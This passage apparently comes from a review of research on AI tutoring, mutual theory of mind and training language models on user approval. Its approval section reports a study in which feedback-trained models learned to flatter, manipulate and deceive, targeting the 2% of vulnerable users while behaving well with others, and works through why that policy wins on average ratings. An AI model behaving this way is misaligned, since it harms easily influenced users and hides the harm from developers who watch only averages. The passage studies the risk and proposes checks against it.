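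Most of the language models scored close to the best possible teacher, and that teacher's reasoning matched their choices better than the simpler rules did. People were more divided, with one group reasoning about the student and another following the points. In the earlier study, people taught better if they first marked three connections the student might not know, and the benefit lasted after they stopped marking them. The same exercise did not reliably help the models and sometimes made their teaching worse, even though they marked sensible connections. Fitting a formula to a model's choices therefore doesn't show that the model reaches them the way a person would. The task also states the student's options exactly, whereas a real pupil's mistakes can have causes that no one has listed in advance.

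*StudentBench* (2026) measured learning among 2,383 real students practising for the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools. It compared AI tutoring, expert human tutoring and no tutoring. Gains from AI and human tutoring were statistically equivalent. One AI tutor cost about half a cent per percentage point gained, compared with $4.81 for a human tutor.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Of the pupils who had support from Google's LearnLM model, 66.2% solved new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% of those who had only human tutors. Google was testing its own model and called the trial exploratory.

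Neither result shows that the tutors adapted to each learner. In the maths part of *StudentBench*, faster replies were associated with more messages, more correct practice and larger gains, so some of the benefit may come from doing more exercises. *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (2025) concludes that language models respond mostly to the surface of what a student writes and make little use of deeper data about the learner, although it reports tests of older models such as Llama 3 and GPT-4o.

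A tutor may also misjudge how a beginner thinks. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) compared real learners' spoken reasoning with that of models asked to reason like a novice, and found the models too coherent, wordy and confident. Robots such as Lee's choose lessons by simulating the learner. If a language model did this with a simulated student who never gets confused, it would move on too soon.

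### Measuring understanding in both directions

*Theory of mind* is the ability to infer what others believe and want. In *mutual theory of mind*, a person and an AI system each form and revise an idea of what the other believes and wants. *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (2025) argues that researchers should study how this process changes both sides' behaviour during a shared task, instead of giving psychological tests to the AI system alone.

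In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had 68 people make burgers in a video game with an agent based on GPT-4o mini. Everyone played with two versions of the agent, one of which inferred the person's intentions from their actions and messages. This version did not significantly improve the team's score, but people felt it understood them better.

The researchers also varied who could send messages. Pairs in which both partners could send them scored lowest, averaging 165 with the agent that inferred intentions, compared with 181 for pairs that couldn't communicate in words. Most people with the option sent less than one message per game, because clicking the message buttons distracted them from cooking, and they relied on watching what the agent did. This supports the robot researchers' interest in actions as messages, at least when there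 is little time to talk. In slower work, such as writing a report together, partners would have fewer actions to watch and more time to read.

In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) also found that users' sense of being understood and the AI's performance did not always improve together. They used prompts and extra training to raise the scores of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B on theory-of-mind tests. None of the methods significantly improved how well the models helped with maths, coding or document editing. The best method changed GPT-4o's accuracy in one set of conversations from 83.18% to 83.43%. GPT-4o got significantly better at counselling, but in a study with 100 people, the improvements were often too small for users to notice. These are older models, and a newer one might benefit more from knowing what a user believes.

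### Learning from approval

Many conversations end with the user clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A developer can use these ratings to train a model to get more approval, but the model can also influence what people approve of. Flattering a user may earn a better rating than correcting their mistake.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) studies language models trained on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

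Suppose honest answers please 70% of users, while manipulative ones please 95% of the vulnerable users and 10% of the others. With 2% of users vulnerable, the averages would be:

- Honest with everyone: 70%
- Manipulative with everyone: 0.02 × 95% + 0.98 × 10% = 11.7%
- Manipulative only with vulnerable users: 0.02 × 95% + 0.98 × 70% = 70.5%

Training for approval therefore favours the third policy. A developer who watches only the average would see half a percentage point of improvement and no sign of harm.

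An assistance game treats approval as evidence about what people want, which removes the system's direct incentive to seek approval. The system must still account for its own influence on that approval. If a sales pitch persuades 90% of people whether or not the product suits them, then by Bayes' rule their agreement is no evidence that it does. A system that ignored the effect of its pitch would wrongly count every sale as evidence of a preference.

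Good teaching changes people's minds, so a change in what someone approves of does not by itself show manipulation. Some measures from the robot studies, though designed for other purposes, could help tell the two apart. The drone-racing coach was meant to improve how well the learner would fly if help stopped, and a developer could similarly test whether users can solve a problem or judge an argument without the system. This works for skills, but advice about what to value has no correct answer to test against. For such advice, someone other than the system could tell users about the drawbacks it left out, as the scouts' fuller explanations did, and ask whether they still agree. Williams and Carroll's result is also a reason to check how a system treats its most easily influenced users, and not only how it treats users on average.

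### What carries over from robots

The basic calculation applies to words as well as movements. A listener learns more from an instruction to take the spotted red mushroom if they know what else the speaker could have said and how long the speaker expects them to act alone. A fluent explanation from a chatbot could probably also make people overrate their understanding, as the list of points did in Lee's skateboard game.

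Other results depend on the person and the robot sharing a reward, including Milli and Dragan's proof that a pedagogic person does at least as well as a literal one. If a system is instead rewarded for approval or sales, a person can end up worse off by telling it more. For example, if someone mentions being lonely, a good assistant could use that to suggest a club to join, but a manipulative one could use it to choose its flattery.

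Most robots in these studies also had a *known set of targets*. Even AssistanceZero, with its enormous number of possible houses, was limited to arrangements of blocks. Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero, so a system with a fixed list cannot learn a target that isn't on it. Language partly solves this, because a person can say "none of those, I want to cancel the trip". The system then needs a way to add that target, and it has no past evidence about how likely it was.

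The assumption of a *stable person* is the hardest to keep. Methods for tracking teachers who change let the strategy vary but assume a fixed target, and a conversation can change the target too. Someone who asks for a beach holiday may hear about the mountains and prefer them, perhaps because they have learned something or perhaps because the mountain hotels were easier for the system to book. The system would see the same booking and the same thumbs-up in either case.
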